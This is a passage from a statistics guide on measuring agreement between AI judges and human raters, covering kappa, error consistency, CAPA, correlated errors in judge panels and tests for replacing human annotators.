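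Warrens warns against merging labels on statistical grounds alone, because the new labels may be more reliable but make less sense. If raters keep confusing fraud with privacy violations, merging the two hides the confusion without resolving it. That may be acceptable if the same rules apply to both. Otherwise, it is better to clarify the definitions and have raters label a new sample. Finding out how raters would behave with fewer labels also requires a new sample, since a rater who must choose between safe and unsafe may not divide the "dual-use" requests as the analyst did.

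Reports should give agreement before and after merging labels, using the same coefficient, and include the full agreement table if possible. Readers can use the full table to calculate agreement under any merger, but they can't recover the original labels from a merged table. Reports should also give agreement with and without ties, as *MindTailor* (2026), a study of AI emotional support, does for each pair of AI judges. One pair agreed on 66% of comparisons when ties were included and on 82% of those where neither judge called a tie. Reports that leave out ties should state how many items remain, how often each rater called a tie, and whether verdicts that conflict when the answers are swapped count as ties.

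## Comparing AI models with each other on multiple-choice questions

Two AI models that are each right on 80% of a set of four-option questions, with unrelated errors, will give the same answer about 65% of the time. S, which sets chance agreement at 1/4, would be 0.54 for these models. Almost all of their agreement comes from questions they both get right, so it doesn't show whether one model could catch the other's mistakes. To find that out, a developer has to treat the matches that accuracy alone would produce as chance agreement.

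Cohen's kappa doesn't solve this, because it calculates chance agreement from base rates and an option's letter has no fixed meaning. Option B may be "Paris" in one question and "osmosis" in the next, so how often a model answers B shows at most a preference for that position. Safety labels are different, since "unsafe" means the same thing for every reply.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, asked whether people and image-recognition networks fail on the same pictures. They recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong. If two raters have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and independent errors, they are both right with probability a₁a₂ and both wrong with probability (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), so

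E = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

A is now the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Error consistency is (A − E)/(1 − E), which is Cohen's kappa for the labels "right" and "wrong". For two models that each have 80% accuracy, E is 0.68. If both are right on 70% of questions and both are wrong on 10%, A is 0.80 and error consistency is 0.12/0.32, or 0.375.

In Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, the networks were more consistent with each other than people were. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero on two of the three kinds of altered image.

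In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret error consistency between two equally accurate raters as the share of results that one copies from the other. A value of 0.375 is what we would see if one rater copied the other's result on 37.5% of questions and was right or wrong independently on the rest.

This reading of error consistency fails when the models' accuracies differ. If one model is right 95% of the time and another 70%, error consistency can't exceed 0.22, even if the weaker model misses every question the stronger one misses. It is always 0 if exactly one model makes no errors, and undefined if neither makes any. Estimates were also noisy in Klein and colleagues' simulations, where 95% confidence intervals were still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions, so a difference of 0.1 between two tasks of that size could easily be due to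 chance.

### From error consistency to CAPA

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they are different answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct this by counting only identical answers as agreement. The expected agreement then has to change too. As in the fallible-rater model, two models that both err are assumed to pick the same wrong option with probability 1/(k − 1). This gives

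E = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

If A is still the ordinary observed agreement, (A − E)/(1 − E) is now chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. When questions have different numbers of options, 1/(k − 1) is replaced by its average over all questions. CAPA is zero for raters who fit the fallible-rater model. With two options, it equals error consistency.

Suppose two models are each 80% accurate and agree on 75% of questions.

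| Options (k) | Expected matches on wrong answers | E | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.680 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.013 | 0.653 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.644 | 0.30 |

CAPA rises as options are added because two models become less likely to choose the same wrong answer by chance. The effect is modest here because accurate models seldom err together by chance. If both models were 50% accurate and agreed on 55% of questions, CAPA would rise from 0.10 with two options to 0.38 with ten.

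These calculations use each model's final answer, but Goel and colleagues normally use the probabilities a model gives to the options. For each question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. A is the average of these sums over all questions. To calculate E, they replace each model's accuracy with the average probability it gives to the correct option.

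In the paper's example, two models answer two questions, each with options A and B. The first model gives A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the second gives it 0.7 and 0.6. A is correct only on the first question. Both models choose A both times, so error consistency is 1, but CAPA is only 0.21 because the second model assigns A much lower probabilities.

This version can mislead because it mixes similarity with confidence. If two identical models give the correct option a probability of 0.8 on every two-option question, A and E are both 0.68 and CAPA is 0. The version based on final answers is better for someone who cares only about the answers models give, and it is the only one available when a provider doesn't disclose probabilities.

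### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among the questions both models got wrong, they counted how often the two answers matched. If wrong answers are evenly spread, the baseline is 1/(k − 1). They applied the measure to the published answers behind two leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face.

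| Leaderboard | Models | Options | Baseline | Average match when both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 4 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 3–10, mostly 10 | 0.127 | 0.423 |

The models on HELM appear to share more errors than those on Hugging Face, but much of the difference comes from the number of options. Subtracting the baseline reverses the order, giving 0.27 for HELM and 0.30 for Hugging Face. Dividing these results by their largest possible values, as kappa does, makes HELM higher again, at 0.40 versus 0.34. The leaderboards also cover different models, so these averages don't establish which set of questions produces more similar errors.

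Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

The measure doesn't show how often both models are wrong, and CAPA doesn't separate joint failures from identical answers. In two example pairs, all four models are 80% accurate on four-option questions, and each pair agrees on 75% of them.

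| When both models are wrong, they choose | Share of questions both get wrong | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| always the same answer | 7.5% | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| never the same answer | 15% | 0.69 | 0.28 |

If a developer sends every disagreement to a person, the pair that never chooses the same wrong answer is safer, because the person sees every question that both models get wrong. But that pair is worse if the second model has to supply the right answer whenever the first one fails, because both models are wrong on 15% of the questions. The developer needs to know how often both models are wrong and how often they choose the same answer when they are.

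### Tempting options, unused options and wrong answer keys

Both baselines assume that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. If one wrong option is especially plausible, two models can agree more often than the baselines predict without influencing each other or sharing any training. The next table shows what independent models would score on four-option questions.

| Where wrong answers fall | Match when both wrong | CAPA at 80% accuracy | CAPA at 50% accuracy |
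|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly on three options | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 80% on one option, 10% on each of the others | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| All on one option | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

CAPA is much less sensitive to this than the match rate when models are accurate, because few questions are then wrong for both.

Unused options cause a similar problem. Suppose a question has ten options, but six of the wrong ones are so implausible that no model chooses them. When two independent models are both wrong, they will give the same answer one time in three, while the formula uses a rate of one in nine. At 50% accuracy, CAPA would be 0.08 instead of 0.

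AI models tend to choose the same wrong answers. *FinExam-10K* (2026) examined 369 hard finance exam questions that at least one model had got wrong. On the median question, 92% of the wrong answers fell on one option, compared with the 61% expected if each wrong option had been equally likely. On 40% of the questions, all the wrong answers were the same. *FinExam-10K* cautions that exam writers design wrong options around plausible mistakes, so models may choose the same one without sharing an internal cause.

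*ADAGE* (2026), a benchmark of proverb questions, reports that 53–65% of wrong answers fell on the most popular wrong option, depending on the language. It compares this with 33%, the share each wrong option would get if wrong answers were spread evenly. That baseline is too low, because the most popular option will usually get more than an even share by chance. If two models err and each picks one of three wrong options at random, the most popular option will get 67% of the wrong answers on average. With six models, it will get 54%. *FinExam-10K* accounts for this by calculating the maximum expected by chance from the number of wrong answers to each question.

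An analyst could estimate the baseline from each option's popularity among a large group of other models. However, popularity may depend on the models' ability, so a baseline built from weak models may be wrong for strong ones. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) analysed 189 language models on 31,554 questions and found that which wrong option a model chooses gives substantial information beyond whether it answered correctly.

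Errors in the answer key are a more serious problem for accurate models. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) lists such errors, along with questions that have a second correct option, among the causes of clustered wrong answers in student exams. Suppose two models are truly right on 95% of four-option questions, with independent and evenly spread errors, but the key is wrong on 3% of the questions. Both models will usually give the true answer to those questions and be marked wrong. Among all questions where both are marked wrong, their answers will then match 89% of the time, and CAPA will be 0.35. For models that are truly right on 60% of questions, the same faulty key would raise the match rate only from 33% to 36%. Before concluding that two strong models share blind spots, someone should read the questions on which they gave the same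 "wrong" answer.

### Do judges favour models that make similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues tested this with 39 models and nine judges. They used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro that can also be answered without seeing the options. MMLU-Pro is a benchmark of hard questions in 14 fields. Each model answered the questions both as multiple choice and as free text. They calculated CAPA between models and judges from the multiple-choice answers. The judges, all open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

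The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. (An appendix gives 0.90 for CAPA and 0.85 for error consistency.) Much of this comes from accuracy, since better models should get higher scores and are also more likely to resemble a good judge. Holding multiple-choice accuracy constant reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. It was lowest for Llama 3.3 70B, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.60, and highest for Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma judges.

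Multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect control because the judges were marking free text. Goel and colleagues report that the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did particularly well in free text compared with multiple choice, and five of the nine judges come from those two families. If these judges are most similar to models in their own family, some of their apparent favouritism may reflect better free-text answers. Goel and colleagues also had five judges mark the free-text answers while seeing the correct ones. Controlling for those marks instead of multiple-choice accuracy would be a stronger test.

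The same problem affects their opening example. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama model had scored 51% on multiple-choice questions and Qwen2.5 7B had scored 41%, but that gap may have been smaller in free text.

Kim and colleagues' experiment shows how shared errors can distort scores even when a judge has no preference at all. They used one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for marking the others. A model's score is then simply its agreement with the judge, so

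score − true accuracy = (share of questions with the same wrong answer) − (share where the model is right and the judge is wrong)

Suppose the judge is 80% accurate and a weaker model is 40% accurate. If the model is right and the judge wrong on 4% of all questions, both are wrong on 16%. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, grading the model against the judge's answers adds 9.6 points to its score and removes 4, for a total of 45.6%. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on HELM, where judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

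### Learning from a weaker model

Shared errors also matter when one model is trained on another's labels. In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model, the student, learns from a weaker supervisor's labels. Goel and colleagues paired each of four weak models (1–3 billion parameters) with each of three stronger ones (7–9 billion) and trained each pair on 15 language tasks, for 180 runs.

Students improved more when they were less similar to their supervisors before training. The correlation between similarity, measured by CAPA, and improvement was −0.85. It weakened to −0.35 when the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, so most of the original correlation may reflect how much the student had left to learn.

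On average, the student's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the supervisor's 79.2%. To find out where the gain came from, the researchers also trained the strong models on correct labels. On questions that the models trained on correct labels still got wrong but the supervisor got right, the students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that the supervisor had and the student lacked. Some of it may instead come from borderline questions, where another round of training could change the answer anyway. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations, and that proving causation would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

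### Do more capable models make more similar errors?

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in its group that came from other developers. On both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, average CAPA was higher among more accurate models. Kim and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure, after accounting for company and, where known, the models' architecture and size.

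One possible explanation is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models are always right on easy questions and right 60% of the time on hard ones, with independent errors, and half the questions are hard. Each model is 80% accurate overall. Both are wrong on 8% of questions, twice the rate the formula gives. With four options, error consistency is 0.25 and CAPA is 0.15. The match rate stays at 1/3 if wrong answers are evenly spread, so this difference in difficulty doesn't affect it.

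Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, repeated the analysis with a baseline that accounts for difficulty. They estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each answer option of each question, so the baseline also accounts for tempting wrong options. With this baseline, most of the excess agreement measured against the Goel and Kim baselines shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became negative.

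Jo and colleagues consider it undecided whether the models' errors in HELM are independent. Difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers, so an error that every model shares makes the question look hard. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models from HELM, these hardly seemed correlated, and the correlation appeared only as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of shared errors. On the Hugging Face data, models formed two clusters that seemed to follow developers and model families rather than ability, which they take as evidence of some real shared structure.

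Goel and colleagues checked difficulty in a different way and found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. That doesn't rule out the explanation, since average difficulty doesn't show which wrong option is tempting. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, because they make accurate models look more alike.

An error that both models make goes unnoticed whatever its cause, so the cause makes little difference to someone relying on a judge today, but it matters when choosing a replacement. If shared training is responsible, a differently trained judge may help, but if the questions are hard for every current model, switching to an equally capable model from another company probably won't.

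### Correlated errors in panels of judges

Some developers use a panel of AI judges and take a majority vote, hoping that the judges' errors will cancel out. How much a panel helps depends on the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ. If n judges have equal error rates, the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of a single judge. With independent judges it would be 1/n. The panel therefore has the same variance as

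n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As the panel grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.4, no number of judges can be worth more than 2.5.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on three language tasks where 100 people had labelled each item. In the first two, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the nine together were equivalent to 2.2 and 2.4 independent judges. In the third, they chose between two explanations, and the figure was 2.5. The majority vote was at best 0.2 points more accurate than the best single judge, and on two tasks it was less accurate. When all nine agreed on the first task, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost always have been right.

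These figures come from recording each verdict only as right or wrong. With three labels, two judges can both be wrong and still disagree, so the comparison between the two-label and three-label tasks has the same weakness as error consistency. The reference label was also the majority's choice, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' shared errors may be defensible minority opinions.

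Sampling the same judge several times helps even less. In Yang and colleagues' study of judge upgrades, errors in repeated votes correlated at 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models on LLMBar. Using different model families helped somewhat in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels, where the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge.

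Among the strongest models, changing provider may not reduce correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on general preference pairs, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The correlation was 0.60 on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety preferences. Five small open-weight judges had correlations of 0.20 on the general pairs and 0.29 on the safety pairs.

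Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, and the correlations between leading models hardly changed. But they measured difficulty by the open-weight judges' errors, which had a correlation of only 0.07 with the leading models' errors on the general pairs. Adjusting for such a weak predictor couldn't have lowered the correlations much.

They also tested the effect of mistakes in the reference labels by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, which barely changed the correlation among ten open-weight judges. Those judges were only about 63% accurate, so the test does not show that label mistakes would matter as little for stronger judges. If 3% of the reference labels were wrong, the errors of two independent judges that were each 95% accurate would appear to have a correlation of 0.33.

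Mixing strong and weak judges makes a panel's errors more independent, but it doesn't always make the verdict more accurate. On the general pairs, adding the five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone. On the safety pairs, where the leading models had much less of an advantage, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for those three.

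## Putting tasks on a common footing and reporting the result

Suppose a person and an AI judge have a kappa of 0.49 on whether a reply refuses a request, a kappa of 0.60 on which of eight harms the reply could cause, and a quadratic kappa of 0.67 on how severe the harm is. These figures don't show which task the judge does best, because the tasks have different label sets and the coefficients treat disagreement differently. Two common practices, looking up each figure in a table of verbal grades and averaging figures from many tasks, don't solve this problem.

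### Verbal grades for kappa

Landis and Koch proposed the best-known grades in 1977. They call agreement fair from 0.21 to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that.

Equally good raters can receive different grades on this scale, and Bakeman found the same problem with another set of grades. In the fallible-rater model, the agreement between raters who are each right 85% of the time is "moderate" when there are two equally common labels and "substantial" when there are ten. It is only "fair" when there are two labels and one is correct for 10% of items. Quadratic weights can also raise the grade on a five-point scale from "fair" to "substantial".

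Authors also use verbal labels for kappa loosely. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark for writing appeal judgments, describes a kappa of 0.452 between an AI judge and legal experts as "substantial agreement", although it is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale.

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, object to the common requirement that kappa exceed 0.6. They argue that the threshold dates from when two graduate students with detailed guidelines labelled balanced material. Crowd workers now judge subjective or rare things. Kappas for the toxicity of online discussions, for example, are between 0.2 and 0.4.

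*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises researchers to set a target before annotation begins, based on what they need the labels for. For example, an oversight team might require that the judge miss at most 5% of the replies a person would escalate.

### Averages over unlike tasks

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared kappas from ten of them for agreement between AI judges and human experts. The kappas ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78.

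The tasks have little in common. The highest kappa is for judging the quality of medical images, while sorting clinical risk into four classes gave 0.67. In the fallible-rater model, a kappa of 0.78 implies an accuracy of 94% with two equally common labels and 90% with eight. A different mix of tasks could therefore change the median even if the judges were equally accurate. The median can also depend on which result is taken from each study. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when validating medical concepts, but only 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts. The 0.24 can't be among the ten kappas, since the lowest of those is 0.59.

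Li and colleagues also cite a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59 to show what happens when one rating dominates. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.51, which is roughly what two equally common labels would produce. They therefore show no sign of skew if the task had two labels, but a lot of skew if it had five. Reviewers need the number of labels and the base rates to tell these cases apart.

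Results measured with different coefficients also should not be ranked together. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared AI judges with people on 20 language tasks, using kappa for categories and rank correlation for graded scales. Each choice is reasonable for its own tasks, but consistent leniency by one rater lowers kappa and leaves rank correlation unchanged. Even without it, two raters with a latent correlation of 0.8 would have a rank correlation of 0.79 on a very fine scale and a kappa of 0.59 on a median split into safe and unsafe.

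Pooling labels from different tasks before calculating kappa inflates it, as happened with the clinicians' labels in *DistressBench*. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) had five experts rate an AI assistant's answers on four dimensions. Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for completeness and between 0.12 and 0.27 for the other three, and the four values averaged about 0.3. When the researchers pooled the ratings from all four dimensions, kappa was 0.54. They recommend interpreting each dimension separately.

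### Reducing every task to the same decision

The most direct remedy is to compare tasks on a decision they share, such as whether to escalate a reply to a human reviewer. Before seeing the raters' labels, the team writes down which labels on each task lead to escalation. It then recodes both raters' labels as "escalate" or "don't escalate" and calculates the same coefficient from each task's two-by-two table.

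Granqvist and colleagues did something similar with one of their dimensions, whether the assistant stayed within its role. The labels were "below target", "on target" and "above target". Weighted kappa doesn't suit these labels because the outer two are opposite failures, even though the three look like an ordered scale. For their later analysis, the researchers scored both failures as 0 and "on target" as 1.

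This method assumes that the decision is the same on every task. If replies are escalated to a suicide-prevention specialist on one task and to a general moderation queue on another, errors have different consequences. The samples also need similar proportions of replies that need escalation, because kappa still depends on base rates. The method ignores distinctions that may matter later. For example, a judge that labels every self-harm reply as fraud is scored as correct on those replies if both labels lead to escalation, even though the replies go to the wrong team.

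### Comparing the judge with people on the same items

A modest kappa between a person and a judge may be as high as anyone could expect if people also disagree with each other. Unclear instructions, difficult items, skew and the number of labels also affect agreement between people, so comparing the two figures removes some of the influence of these factors.

Wong and colleagues developed a method for comparing two groups of raters who label the same items. Their cross-kappa is one minus observed over expected disagreement, calculated only from pairs with one rater in each group. They then adjust it for disagreement within the groups:

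normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa/√(agreement within group 1 × agreement within group 2)

They tested this on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. For awe, kappa was only 0.12 within Mexico City and within Budapest, and 0.08 between the two cities. The normalised value is therefore 0.69, so the two groups of raters were fairly similar despite the low kappas. For contentment, kappa was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between the two cities. A threshold of 0.6 would have rejected the labels for awe and accepted Kuala Lumpur's labels for contentment.

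Running a single AI judge twice doesn't make it a group, because it tends to repeat its errors. A simpler ratio, person–judge kappa divided by person–person kappa, avoids this problem. A ratio of 1 means the judge agrees with a person as much as another person does. Wong and colleagues suggest a similar ratio for comparing a crowd with experts.

The ratio reduces the effect of the label set but doesn't remove it. If people are right 90% of the time and a judge 85%, with independent errors, the human-judge kappa is 0.56 with two equally common labels and 0.73 with eight, while the ratios are 0.88 and 0.94. When people barely agree with each other, the ratio is unreliable because a small error in measuring their agreement changes it a lot.

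Agreement must also be measured the same way for the judge and for people. Researchers often compare a judge with the consensus of several people, but compare those people only with each other. Suppose five people and a judge are each right 85% of the time on two equally common labels. Any two of them have a kappa of 0.49, but the judge's kappa with the people's majority vote is 0.66, because the majority is right 97% of the time. The judge looks better than a person although it is equally accurate. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 between its judges and labels combined from five experts, and 0.66 to 0.88 between its judges and the individual experts.

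### Tests for replacing a person with a judge

Some researchers have turned the human reference into a pass mark. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 AI judges on 1,994 answers that three people had also scored. They averaged each judge's kappa with the three people and calculated

z = (judge's average kappa − average kappa between people)/(standard deviation of the kappas between people)

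A judge counts as human-like if z is between −1 and 1, and as "super-consistent" if z is above 1. Of the 36 judges that first passed a correlation test, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent.

Three people form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is very uncertain, and adding more items won't fix that. The standard deviation also makes z a poor measure for comparing tasks, because a judge whose kappa is 0.03 below the human average has a z of −3 if the standard deviation is 0.01, but −0.6 if it is 0.05. In the published scores, GPT-4.5 has a higher kappa than Bagel 34B (0.806 against 0.804) but a lower z (0.90 against 1.01), which is impossible if both use the same human average and standard deviation. Han and colleagues write that these human figures depend on which judge is in the group, but their formula for them uses only pairs of people.

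Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, present a test of whether using the judge is a better choice than recruiting another annotator. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test sets aside one annotator at a time and measures how often the judge matches the remaining annotators at least as well as that annotator does, and how often the reverse is true. A statistical test compares the two shares, with a margin in the judge's favour because it is cheaper. The judge passes if it beats at least half the annotators after a correction for multiple tests. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some prompt.

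They also average the judge's shares across annotators and recommend this "average advantage probability" for comparing judges on many types of task. But it isn't corrected for chance. If people always agree, a judge that guesses will score 0.50 with two labels and 0.125 with eight.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version for tasks where different people label different items. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one with the judge's label. The judge passes if the drop in alpha is significantly smaller, at the 5% level, than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − human alpha). The permitted drop is therefore 0.01 if human alpha is 0.90 and 0.08 if it is 0.20.

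With the default prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Every judge passed on one dataset where human alpha was 0.72, but none passed on another where it was 0.90, so high human agreement doesn't mean that a judge can replace a person. A pass is meaningless when human agreement is very low, because in simulations a judge that guessed at random could pass when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if human alpha is at least 0.2. They also found that good judges passed more easily when there were more labels, so a judge that fails with two labels may need a larger sample.

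Comparing passes and failures across tasks can be misleading. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested whether replacing a person with GPT-4o mini left alpha practically unchanged. The model passed when rating films from 1 to 5 and failed when rating the truth of political statements on a three-level scale. They conclude that AI models are better suited to rating preferences than to checking facts. But alpha hardly changed on either task, staying at 0.199 for films and rising from 0.098 to 0.100 for statements. On the statements, random labels came closer to passing than the model did, with a p-value of 0.092 against 0.155, so the test can't support a conclusion about fact-checking.

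The results of all these methods depend on which people the judge is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one AI judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles. The judge's average correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowd workers. Each crowd worker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowd workers weren't answering at random. The experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did.

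The human reference also depends on how the experts did their scoring. Their alpha was 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second, when they could see each other's earlier scores. A judge with an alpha of 0.6 would be above the first figure and below the second.

### Converting to a model parameter

An analyst can convert kappa on unordered labels to an implied accuracy or corrected accuracy, and ratings on a scale to a latent correlation. Each conversion removes the effect of the label set if its model's assumptions hold. These include independent errors for the first conversion and normally distributed impressions for the second.

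The resulting numbers can be compared only if they come from the same model. With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.49 implies an accuracy of 0.85 in the fallible-rater model and a latent correlation of 0.70 in the other model. Both numbers describe the same agreement table, so an accuracy of 0.85 doesn't indicate better agreement than a latent correlation of 0.80. A latent correlation can't be calculated for labels such as eight types of harm, because they have no order.

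### Accuracy against trusted human labels

If human labels are good enough to serve as the truth, the team can measure the judge's errors directly. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe replies that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing judges that will compare how often different models misbehave. It ranks judges in the same order as Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. The reason for using J is simple. If a share p of a model's replies is unsafe, the judge flags

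(1 − specificity) + J × p

The first term is the same for every model, so the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by J. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.85, J is 0.70. If 10% of one model's replies are unsafe and 20% of another's, the judge flags 22% and 29%, a difference of 7 points instead of 10.

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on base rates as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the earlier example of raters who are 85% accurate, kappa fell from 0.49 to 0.04 as unsafe replies became rarer, but balanced accuracy would remain 0.85. It does depend on the number of labels. With k labels, it is the average of the share correct for each label, and random guessing scores about 1/k. Tasks should therefore be reduced to the same decision before they are compared on this measure.

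Mistakes in the reference labels can badly distort a judge's measured accuracy when unsafe replies are rare. Suppose 5% of replies are unsafe, the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, those of the human reference labels are both 0.95, and the errors are independent. Half the replies labeled unsafe in the reference are actually safe, so the judge's measured sensitivity is 0.50 and its balanced accuracy appears to be 0.70 instead of 0.90. Having several people check every reply marked unsafe would remove most of this error.

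Balanced accuracy also weights the two kinds of error equally and is little help in estimating workload. Even with perfect reference labels, only about a third of this judge's flags would be correct. The report should give sensitivity and specificity separately so readers can apply their own error weights and base rates.

### One comparison worked through

For the three tasks at the start of this section, suppose the labels on the refusal and harm tasks are equally common. The severity scale has four points, half the replies score 3 or 4, and the latent correlation is 0.8. The last two rows use human reference figures invented for this example.

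| | Refusal | Type of harm | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 2 | 8 | 4, ordered |
| Person–judge coefficient | kappa 0.49 | kappa 0.60 | quadratic kappa 0.67 |
| Model parameter | accuracy 0.85 | accuracy 0.80 | latent correlation 0.80 |
| Kappa on escalation | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Person–person kappa on escalation (invented) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Ratio to human reference (invented) | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

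Kappa is higher for type of harm than for refusal, but implied accuracy is lower, so by that measure raters choose the wrong label more often when they classify harms. Corrected accuracy is again higher for harm, at 0.77 compared with 0.70 for refusal, because it doesn't count lucky guesses as correct.

Severity doesn't fit into either ranking because the latent model has no correct label and therefore no accuracy. But all three tasks can share a decision, which is whether to escalate a reply. Suppose the team escalates replies that comply with a request on the refusal task, replies with any of four serious harms on the harm task, and replies rated 3 or 4 on the severity task. Half the replies then qualify on each task. Kappa on this decision is about the same for harm and severity and lower for refusal.

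Type of harm does better here than its accuracy suggests because some errors no longer matter. Three of the seven possible wrong labels lead to the same action as the right one, so if errors are evenly spread, three in seven have no effect on the action. That assumption matters because the person and the judge disagree about the type of harm on 35% of replies. Kappa on escalation would be 0.30 if every disagreement involved one serious and one minor harm, and 1 if none did. The published kappa of 0.60 is compatible with both, so the full agreement table is needed to tell how many disagreements affect escalation.

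The invented human figures change the result again. On refusal, the judge agrees with a person almost as well as another person does, and it falls furthest short of that standard on type of harm. In the fallible-rater model, the human figures imply that the judge is right about escalation 85% of the time on refusal and 84% on type of harm, while people are right 85% and 95% of the time. The judge is about equally accurate on both tasks, but it falls further short on type of harm because people are much better at recognising serious harms.

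A team that wants to replace human reviewers should give most weight to the ratio, since it shows what the team would lose. If nobody reviews the replies now, the judge's own error rate matters more.

### Intervals for a difference between tasks

Two kappas may differ because of which items happened to be sampled. The bootstrap estimates how large this effect could be. The analyst randomly draws as many items as the sample contains, with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all, and then recalculates kappa, including its chance agreement. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

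If the two tasks have different items, the analyst draws a new sample for each task in every repetition and records the difference between the coefficients. If both tasks use the same replies, the analyst should draw one sample per repetition and use it for both, since a confusing reply may lower agreement on both tasks. All the labels for an item must stay together. To get an interval for the ratio to human agreement, the analyst recalculates both kappas from the same sample in each repetition.

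In the worked comparison, kappa on escalation is 0.11 higher for type of harm than for refusal. The approximate standard error given earlier for kappa shows roughly what a bootstrap would find:

| Separate replies per task | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| 300 | −0.02 to 0.24 |
| 500 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 to 0.18 |

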